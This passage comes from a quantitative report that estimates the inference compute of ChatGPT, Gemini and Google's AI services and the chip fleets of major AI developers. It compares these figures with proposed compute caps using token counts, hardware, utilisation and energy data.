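- 10 billion active parameters: 1.2 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 20 billion: 1.2 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^10 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 100 billion: 1.2 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

These results cover all of Google. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the APIs processed 19 billion tokens a minute. If the total includes those tokens, Google's own products account for about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s of the middle figure.

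Caching could lower all of these figures. Epoch AI thinks Google's total very likely includes both input and output tokens, and uses an illustrative ratio of eight input tokens to one output token. At that ratio, output would be only about 130 million tokens a second. If 80 per cent of the input came from a cache, as Epoch AI assumes for software engineers using coding agents, only 29 per cent of all tokens would need full processing. The middle estimate would then fall from 4.8 × 10^19 to about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Summaries in Google Search probably reuse less text than coding agents do, so the true reduction may be smaller.

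Google's API traffic suggests that its total may have since grown to between 1.8 and 2.4 billion tokens a second. At that rate, a model with 20 billion active parameters would need 7 × 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is roughly 5 billion tokens a second, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a model with 20 billion active parameters.

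### ChatGPT's messages

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's token count, so its estimate has to start from messages. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o wrote 500 tokens in reply to a typical question:

500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion active parameters = 10^14 FLOP per message

The paper called 500 tokens per reply generous, because an analysis of a large set of chatbot conversations had found an average reply of under 300 tokens. It left out the user's question, since a few typed sentences add little to the total.

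ChatGPT handled about a billion messages a day when Epoch AI made this estimate, which implies 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day implies 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the 4.3 billion a day (50,000 a second) estimated for autumn 2026 implies 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That last figure would be 10^18 FLOP/s if the model had 20 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion.

Estimates of compute per message depend heavily on the assumed message length. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries relied on an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that assumed 4,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and a model with 175 billion parameters. This gives 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP per message, about twenty times Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI considers those assumptions unrepresentative of typical questions, but several developments since early 2025 have increased the compute per message.

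### Reasoning, documents, images and agents

Hidden reasoning can more than double the length of a response. When Epoch AI put five questions to several models, GPT-4o averaged 540 tokens per response and the reasoning model o1 averaged 1,392. At 100 billion active parameters, generating 1,400 tokens takes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP. If every ChatGPT message in autumn 2026 required that much, the service would run at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Five questions are a tiny sample, and some models generate many more reasoning tokens.

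Reading a long document can take more compute than writing the reply. At 100 billion active parameters, reading 10,000 new tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, twenty times as much as a plain message, and reading 100,000 takes at least 2 × 10^16. If one ChatGPT message in a hundred came with a new 100,000-token document, reading those documents would require 10^19 FLOP/s, twice as much as all the plain replies. Follow-up questions about the same document would take far less compute, as long as OpenAI kept it in the cache.

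Epoch AI left images out of its estimate, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many operations each one takes. Many image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture in dozens of steps. If a model with 10 billion parameters represents a picture as 4,000 tokens and refines it 30 times, each image would take about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, and ChatGPT's 2,500 images a second would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is slightly more than all the plain text messages would take if the text model had 100 billion active parameters, although an image generator that needed only a few steps would use much less.

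Video takes even more compute. If a short clip had 100,000 tokens, the same model would need 6 × 10^16 FLOP to make it, not counting attention. A service that made 100 clips a second, or 8.6 million a day, would use another 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

OpenAI's agents for coding and office work could add as much again, although they have only about 35 million weekly users. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person per day. If OpenAI's agent users averaged 1 per cent of that daily rate, they would use about 95 million tokens a second. At 100 billion active parameters, this would take 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s without caching, or about 4 × 10^18 if 80 per cent of the input came from a cache and there were 25 input tokens for each output token, a ratio typical of coding agents.

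### A range for each service

An average ChatGPT message probably requires the model to process between 2,000 and 10,000 new tokens. The lower figure allows for a short question, some earlier conversation and moderate reasoning. For comparison, the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, has about 6,000 input tokens, some of which may come from a cache, and 800 output tokens.

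The table applies the same range to the Gemini app, using the estimates of 0.7 to 2.6 billion messages a day. All rates are averages in FLOP/s. They cover only text processing, except that Google's total probably also includes tokens from images, audio and video.

| Service | New tokens per second | 10 billion active parameters | 20 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products and APIs, May 2026 | 1.2 billion, assuming no caching | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
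| ChatGPT, 2,000 tokens per message | 100 million | 2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^19 |
| ChatGPT, 10,000 tokens per message | 500 million | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Gemini app, low estimate | 16 million | 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Gemini app, high estimate | 300 million | 6 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^19 |

ChatGPT's text therefore requires between 2 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, and a figure near 10^19 seems most likely. Adding images, with the compute assumed for them above, would raise the bottom of the range to about 8 × 10^18 and barely change the top. For the Gemini app, 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s is more plausible than the highest figure in the table, because its free users get a small model.

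The estimates depend most on the average number of active parameters. Raising it from 10 billion to 100 billion increases every estimate tenfold, while assumptions about message length change ChatGPT's estimate by a factor of five and assumptions about caching change Google's by a factor of about three and a half. Without caching, Google's traffic in May would reach 10^20 FLOP/s at an average of about 42 billion active parameters, which is more than Kimi K2.6 uses and less than half as many as Kimi K3 uses.

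## How much computing hardware do these services run on?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The chips' combined peak capacity was about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits or 3.4 × 10^21 at 8 bits, which is 17 or 34 times Aguirre's proposed cap. Roughly half of that capacity served customers, and the rest went to research and training.

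These are peak figures, unlike the achieved rates estimated from tokens. They cover a company's whole fleet, meaning all the AI chips it uses, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### From electrical power to chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing capacity drew at the end of each year: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. No other leading developer has published such a series. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the figures into chips in four steps:

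1. **Power.** Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI's figures cover only computing equipment, without cooling and other building systems. It also allows for rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW and for errors in OpenAI's own count. After these adjustments, the median for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts (MW).
2. **Mix of chips.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so the chips it adds stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, with a delay of about six weeks to six months for installation.
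3. **Power per chip.** An H100 in a standard server needs about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. Equipment outside the server raises this by about 14 per cent, to 1,453 watts. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks needs about 2,090 watts.
4. **Conversion to H100-equivalents.** Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100s.

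A hundred megawatts would therefore run about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 GB200 chips, which together have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. This is why OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than its power. Its power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the number of H100-equivalents rose from 103,000 to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, a 17-fold increase in two years.

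Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The middle 90 per cent of results for the end of 2025 run from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.9 GW did include cooling, the estimate would fall to just over a million, which is still ten times the cap at 16 bits.

A second method estimates the amount of hardware from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the hourly price of renting a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 6 per cent below the 1.74 million estimated from power.

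The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100-equivalents and power implies about 385,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on specific dates, whereas the spending method has to convert an annual total into a rate on a single day. The spending estimate is also less precise, with a 90 per cent range of 1.14 to 2.41 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

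Nvidia's annual report provides a weaker check. It attributes a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue to cloud purchases by an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a fleet of 1.74 million would be at most about 13 per cent of the total.

### The fleets of five developers

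The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five large American developers. The last two columns are the 2025 medians multiplied by the H100's speed in each number format. The 16-bit column assumes that other chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as the H100 does.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits, end of 2025 | Peak FLOP/s at 8 bits, end of 2025 |
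|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^21 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 9.9 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^21 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

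SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops the Grok models. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 for the company's fleet. Even the low end of SpaceXAI's interval is more than five times the cap at 16 bits, so whole fleets exceed the cap despite the uncertainty about their sizes.

The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, involves much more guesswork than the one for OpenAI. It includes the computing that runs DeepMind's models for the Gemini app, AI summaries in Search and business use of Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Gemini for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35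 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent of the total.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on OpenAI's estimate, in a leaked memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small. Anthropic's estimated power capacity was 74 per cent of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would have lowered its bill for that year. It also uses many of Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are probably cheaper than Nvidia's.

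In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each performs about two-thirds as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips alone had a peak capacity of about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs.

Meta's figure excludes the chips used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between that work and its AI laboratory, but Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory gets about half, with a 90 per cent range of 33 to 80 per cent.

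The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. Most of the world's AI hardware was therefore used for other things, such as recommending content, generating images or running smaller companies' models.

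### How much of the hardware serves users?

A chatbot service uses only the part of a computing fleet that runs finished models for customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and training in 2024, so inference took about 26 per cent of the combined total.

These numbers come from documents that journalists saw in September 2024, and they include projections for the last months of the year. The documents listed $1 billion for research, but that figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch AI doubled it to estimate what OpenAI spent in 2024. Without the doubling, inference would have been 31 per cent of the total.

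In 2025 OpenAI divided its spending on computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D. Half of its fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak capacity of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits or 1.7 × 10^21 at 8 bits. Using half the fleet as the estimate for inference assumes that OpenAI split its chips in the same proportion as its spending, and that the average split for the year still applied in December.

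The 870,000 H100-equivalents are an upper limit for ChatGPT, because they also run OpenAI's API, coding agent and video generator. OpenAI has not published a breakdown. If ChatGPT used only a fifth of the inference hardware, that would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak of 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

Anthropic spends a smaller share of its compute budget on serving customers. Its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving Claude users, according to the company's IPO filing (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A third of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. This estimate is rough because the filing covers a later period and inference chips may cost a different amount from training chips.

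Google has not disclosed how DeepMind's hardware is divided between inference and research. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, with low confidence, that research used on the order of a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would leave about 580,000 for running Gemini models. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40 per cent of all Google's computing capacity, which would leave about 200,000. These two estimates imply a peak of 2 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits for running Gemini models, and the Gemini app shares this capacity with Search and business customers.

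### Models that run on cloud companies' chips

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, in products such as Copilot and for customers of its Azure cloud. The power use that OpenAI has disclosed probably excludes these chips. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's fleet, and at most 50 per cent. At the end of 2025, 25 per cent would be about 435,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak capacity of 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could therefore exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on their own.

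These chips could reasonably be left out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably cannot reassign them to research. It used to receive 20 per cent of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosts, but a renegotiation in April 2026 ended that payment. But a cap on each model would have to cover its use on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's chips.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's Claude models to their customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers and counts all the revenue from them as its own, so reports of its computing costs probably already include this use. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ slightly in what they include, and counting both companies' computing the same way would widen OpenAI's lead.

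### When did the fleets pass the thresholds?

OpenAI's whole fleet reached 10^20 16-bit FLOP/s around the end of 2023, more than a year before Aguirre proposed that figure as a cap. Its inference hardware reached the same level about a year later. The table applies the 2024 and 2025 spending shares to the fleet at the end of each year.

| End of | Power | H100-equivalents | Whole fleet, peak FLOP/s (16 bits / 8 bits) | Inference share | Inference hardware, peak FLOP/s (16 bits / 8 bits) |
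|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 / 2.0 × 10^20 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 3.8 × 10^20 / 7.6 × 10^20 | 26% | 1.0 × 10^20 / 2.0 × 10^20 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.7 × 10^21 / 3.4 × 10^21 | About 50% | 8.6 × 10^20 / 1.7 × 10^21 |

The date when OpenAI's inference hardware passed the proposed cap is uncertain by a few months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the company's whole fleet at the end of 2024 is 276,000 to 485,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming steady growth and a constant inference share of 26 per cent, the hardware passed the cap in about October 2024 at the top of that range, or about March 2025 at the bottom. On the median estimate, OpenAI's inference hardware was already at about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s when Aguirre published the proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025.

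On the same assumptions, the inference hardware reached 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision in mid-2024. The whole fleet would have reached that rate in mid-2023 if it was growing as fast then as it did in 2024.

By the end of 2024, the other four developers' fleets had also passed 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI's median estimates for them ranged from 203,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, and even the lowest bound of its intervals, 124,000 for Meta, is above the roughly 101,000 needed. If Google used the same share of DeepMind's hardware for inference as OpenAI did of its own, the hardware running Gemini models would have had a capacity of about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s by then.

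OpenAI passed the lower thresholds even earlier. It finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and if the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP took three months, the chips averaged 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Their peak capacity would have been above Aguirre's 10^18 reporting level and well above the 10^17 licensing level listed for *A Narrow Path*. That plan's prohibition starts at 10^19. OpenAI's fleet had ten times that capacity at the end of 2023, so it had probably passed the prohibition level by the end of 2022, unless it grew more than tenfold in a year.

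### Growth in 2026

OpenAI has not published a power figure for 2026, but Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Each dollar now buys more capacity, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing fleet to more than triple. Some outside forecasts put the fleet at 5 to 6 GW at the end of the year.

If the additional 3.1 to 4.1 GW consisted entirely of GB200 chips, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 5.5 to 6.7 million H100s at the end of 2026. Their peak capacity would be 5.4 to 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, more than 50 times the cap. If half of this capacity still served customers, inference alone would have a peak of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

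Anthropic's filing gives firmer evidence of its growth, though only in terms of spending. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It spent $8.9 billion over the first half of the year, so spending must have risen by about 70 per cent from the first quarter to the second.

The fleet probably grew by less than that. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI thinks this price may be far above the usual rate. Amazon also added about 200,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic in Indiana in the first half of the year. Adding Colossus 1 and the Indiana expansion to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a peak of 1.7 × 10^21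 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is an increase of 40 per cent in six months, excluding Colossus 2 and any other new capacity.

An estimate based on spending is similar. Spending of $5.6 billion a quarter would pay for between 1 and 2 million H100-equivalents, at $1.30 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. The lower price comes from a survey of long-term contracts in August 2025, and rental prices have since risen by about 30 per cent.

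Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 extra chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Epoch AI estimates that they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. These chips alone would provide 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, although Google may not use all of them for Gemini.

The much larger sums in recent announcements mostly pay for hardware that is not yet running. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and the figure rose to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*) reports that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy in August. That campus could draw about five times as much power as OpenAI's entire fleet did at the end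 of 2025.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The leases start between 2026 and 2028, and the company usually secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that customers already want more computing than it can supply.

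Construction delays could slow growth in the meantime. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both companies have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW, with gigawatt-scale projects behind schedule. The forecast of 5 to 6 GW for each company at the end of 2026 dates from May, so it may be too high. Even if OpenAI had added nothing since 2025, its inference capacity would still be more than eight times the cap at 16 bits.

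## Why is the hardware figure so much larger than the token figure?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's inference hardware had a peak capacity of about 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Writing plain replies to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages in mid-2025 took about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 300 times less. The gap is so large partly because chips serving a language model usually achieve only 10 to 20 per cent of their 16-bit peak, and partly because most of OpenAI's inference work is probably something other than short replies, such as hidden reasoning, long documents and requests from business customers.

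The table divides the gap into factors that multiply to about 300. It assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Cause | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's growth between mid-2025 and the end of the year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chips achieve only part of their 16-bit peak | 5 to 10 | 7 |
| Work other than plain replies | 7 to 34 | 15 |
| Unexplained | None to 7 | 2.4 |

The growth factor assumes that ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025 and that each still sent 25 messages a week. That comes to 3 billion messages a day, or 35,000 a second. Plain replies would take 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

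### Memory speed

According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), an H100 can perform about 591 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Writing a token for a single user requires only four operations per byte if each weight takes up 4 bits, since a byte then holds two weights and each weight needs two operations. The chip would therefore use less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity and spend the rest of the time waiting for data.

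Providers reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert processes one token in 32, which raises the requirement to about 4,700 users. A server with eight H100s can hold only about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens in memory. In a benchmark, one such server generated 620 tokens a second, which used 0.6 per cent of its peak 16-bit compute rate.

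Large companies get around this by spreading the experts over many chips. DeepSeek uses groups of 144 chips to write replies, with about two experts on each chip, so thousands of users share every fetch. But batching cannot help with the stored keys and values that attention needs, because each conversation has its own and the chip has to read them again for every new token. Memory speed therefore limits this part of the work at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

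Yuan and Long have a reason to stress the problem, because they are promoting a rival chip with more memory and less arithmetic. But Ma and Patterson (2026), engineers at Google, describe it in much the same way in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, measured at 64 bits, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the chips' memory speed rose only 17-fold.

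### Waiting times and busy hours

Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. In the benchmarks on SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1* page, a B200 chip handles 842 tokens a second when each user receives 78 tokens a second. When each user receives 207, less than three times as many, the chip handles only 93, about a ninth as many.

Replies have to arrive fast enough for people to read comfortably, which limits how many people a server can serve at once. Yuan and Long estimate that a server with eight H100s can write DeepSeek-R1's replies for about 16 people at 17 tokens a second each, or 270 tokens a second in total. Serving a hundred people could roughly double that total, but each would get 6 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

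A service also needs enough chips for its busiest hour. DeepSeek used 278 servers at the peak of one day in early 2025 and 227 on average. It could lend unused servers to its researchers at night, but a company that keeps its spare servers on standby has a lower average utilisation. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google keeps some machines idle to absorb surges and replace failed equipment. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, which evens out the load.

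### Utilisation in practice

In 2025, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 running ChatGPT achieves 10 per cent of its peak 16-bit performance. It called this a rough assumption and reasoned that inference must use chips less fully than training, which often reaches 30 to 50 per cent of peak.

It also estimated utilisation from prices. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model that many companies host, so competition should keep its price close to cost. An H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at its 8-bit peak could generate a million of the model's tokens for about 22 cents, but the average price was $3.50. If the hosts made no profit, their chips were running at about 6 per cent of their 8-bit peak, or 13 per cent of their 16-bit peak. If they did make a profit, utilisation was higher.

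DeepSeek has published much better evidence, from 24 hours of its own service in February 2025. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) gives the speed of each server, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's fuller account. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Tokens.** Users sent 608 billion input tokens, and DeepSeek already had the results for 342 billion of them in its cache. The models processed the other 266 billion and wrote 168 billion. That makes 434 billion new tokens, or 5 million a second.
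2. **Arithmetic.** With 37 billion active parameters, each token takes 74 billion operations, so the service ran at about 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
3. **Chips.** DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. Their combined peak was 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3.6 × 10^18 at 8 bits.
4. **Utilisation.** The achieved rate was 21 per cent of the 16-bit peak and 10 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

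DeepSeek did most of this arithmetic at 8 bits, so the lower percentage better describes how busy the chips were. Including the arithmetic for attention would raise both percentages.

The published speeds are consistent with the totals. At 73,700 input tokens a second per server, including cached ones, processing the input would occupy about 95 servers. At 14,800 output tokens a second, generating the output would occupy 131. The sum is almost exactly the 227 servers that DeepSeek reported. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) converts the speeds into per-chip rates of 4,026 uncached input tokens or 1,850 output tokens a second. Chips therefore reached 15 per cent of their 8-bit peak when processing input and 7 per cent when generating output.

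DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which let the company run large batches, with nearly 90 replies in progress on each writing chip. OpenAI and Anthropic offer faster replies. Epoch AI found speeds of 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 and 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Newer hardware may run closer to its peak. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 would produce 400,000 output tokens a second and process eight input tokens for each one, or 3.6 million tokens a second in total. At 64 billion operations per token, that is 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 32 per cent of the rack's 4-bit peak of 7.2 × 10^17.

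This is probably close to the best a provider could achieve. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark runs of a similar Kimi model, but most of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The estimate also assumes that requests never run out and that no input comes from a cache. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 implies that they would run at only about 10 per cent of their 4-bit peak. Some of that drop occurs because this calculation leaves out attention, which takes up much of the chips' time when inputs are long.

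| Case | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Share of 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight H100s | 0.6% | 0.3% | Not available on this chip |
| Epoch AI's assumption for ChatGPT | 10% | 5% | Not available on this chip |
| Llama 3.1 405B, inferred from prices | 13% | 6% | Not available on this chip |
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | 21% | 10% | Not available on this chip |
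| Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, modelled | 128% | 64% | 32% |

The rack exceeds 100 per cent of its 16-bit peak because it does most of its computation at 4 bits, which is four times as fast as at 16 bits.

Utilisation of 10 to 20 per cent of the 16-bit peak seems reasonable for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's result shows that a large, well-run service can reach the top of that range on older chips. OpenAI had many newer chips, which could raise its utilisation, but faster replies and standby capacity would lower it. With utilisation in that range, its inference hardware would have achieved between 8.6 × 10^19 and 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

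### Work other than plain replies

At the end of 2025, plain replies accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of that achieved rate. The table gives estimates for the hardware's other work, again assuming 100 billion active parameters.

| Work | Assumption | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 35,000 messages a second, 500 tokens each | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| Reasoning, documents and earlier conversation in ChatGPT | 1,500 to 9,500 more new tokens per message | 1 to 7 × 10^19 |
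| API customers | 10 billion tokens a minute, of which 29 to 100 per cent need full processing | 1 to 3 × 10^19 |
| Images, video and OpenAI's own agents | Anything from none to the amount estimated for autumn 2026 | Up to 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Total | | 2.4 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^20 |

The API figure lies between OpenAI's published counts for October 2025 and March 2026. The lower end of its range assumes that customers reuse as much text as coding agents do.

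Coding agents can take hundreds of times as much computation per request as a chatbot. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Anthropic's Claude Code. He typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model. Each prompt used an average of 2.9 million tokens, 96 per cent of which were cached text that the agent was rereading. Processing the remaining 116,000 or so would take about 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters, as much as 230 plain chatbot replies. Hausfather considers himself an unusually heavy user, but his usage still shows how a small number of agent users could use more compute than a large number of people asking short questions.

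These kinds of work also affect utilisation. Long reasoning and agent tasks lower it because they fill memory with stored keys and values, so fewer users fit on a chip at once. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that these tasks increase energy use per query more than tenfold, partly for this reason. By contrast, Ma and Patterson note that image generators that refine a whole picture at once need more arithmetic but not more memory, so they can use a chip's arithmetic units more fully.

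### Energy per prompt

Published energy figures are a third check, because they don't depend on guesses about model size or utilisation. Elsworth and colleagues measured Google's servers in May 2025 and found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure includes the AI chips, the computers that control them, idle machines and cooling. A narrower method that mainly counts the active AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours.

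OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues note that he did not explain how OpenAI calculated this or which equipment the figure covered. The number is plausible, since Epoch AI had estimated 0.3 watt-hours and the Microsoft study has a median of 0.31 for large models served efficiently at scale.

At 0.34 watt-hours each, 3 billion messages a day would use an average of 43 megawatts. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total power capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the half that served customers was about 950 megawatts. If the chips in that half drew 70 per cent of their maximum power on average, as Epoch AI assumes for inference, they used about 665 megawatts, or about 15 times as much as the messages would need.

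The first table implies a larger ratio of 36, the product of its middle values for other work and the unexplained remainder. The two results are compatible if Altman's average query included some reasoning and long inputs, and so took more computation than a plain reply of 500 tokens. In that case, the energy figure already covers part of what the table counts as other work. The average ChatGPT message may also have required more computation in December than in June.

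Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is harder to use in this way because it is a median, and a few very long prompts could raise the average well above it. The figure also dates quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

### The unexplained part

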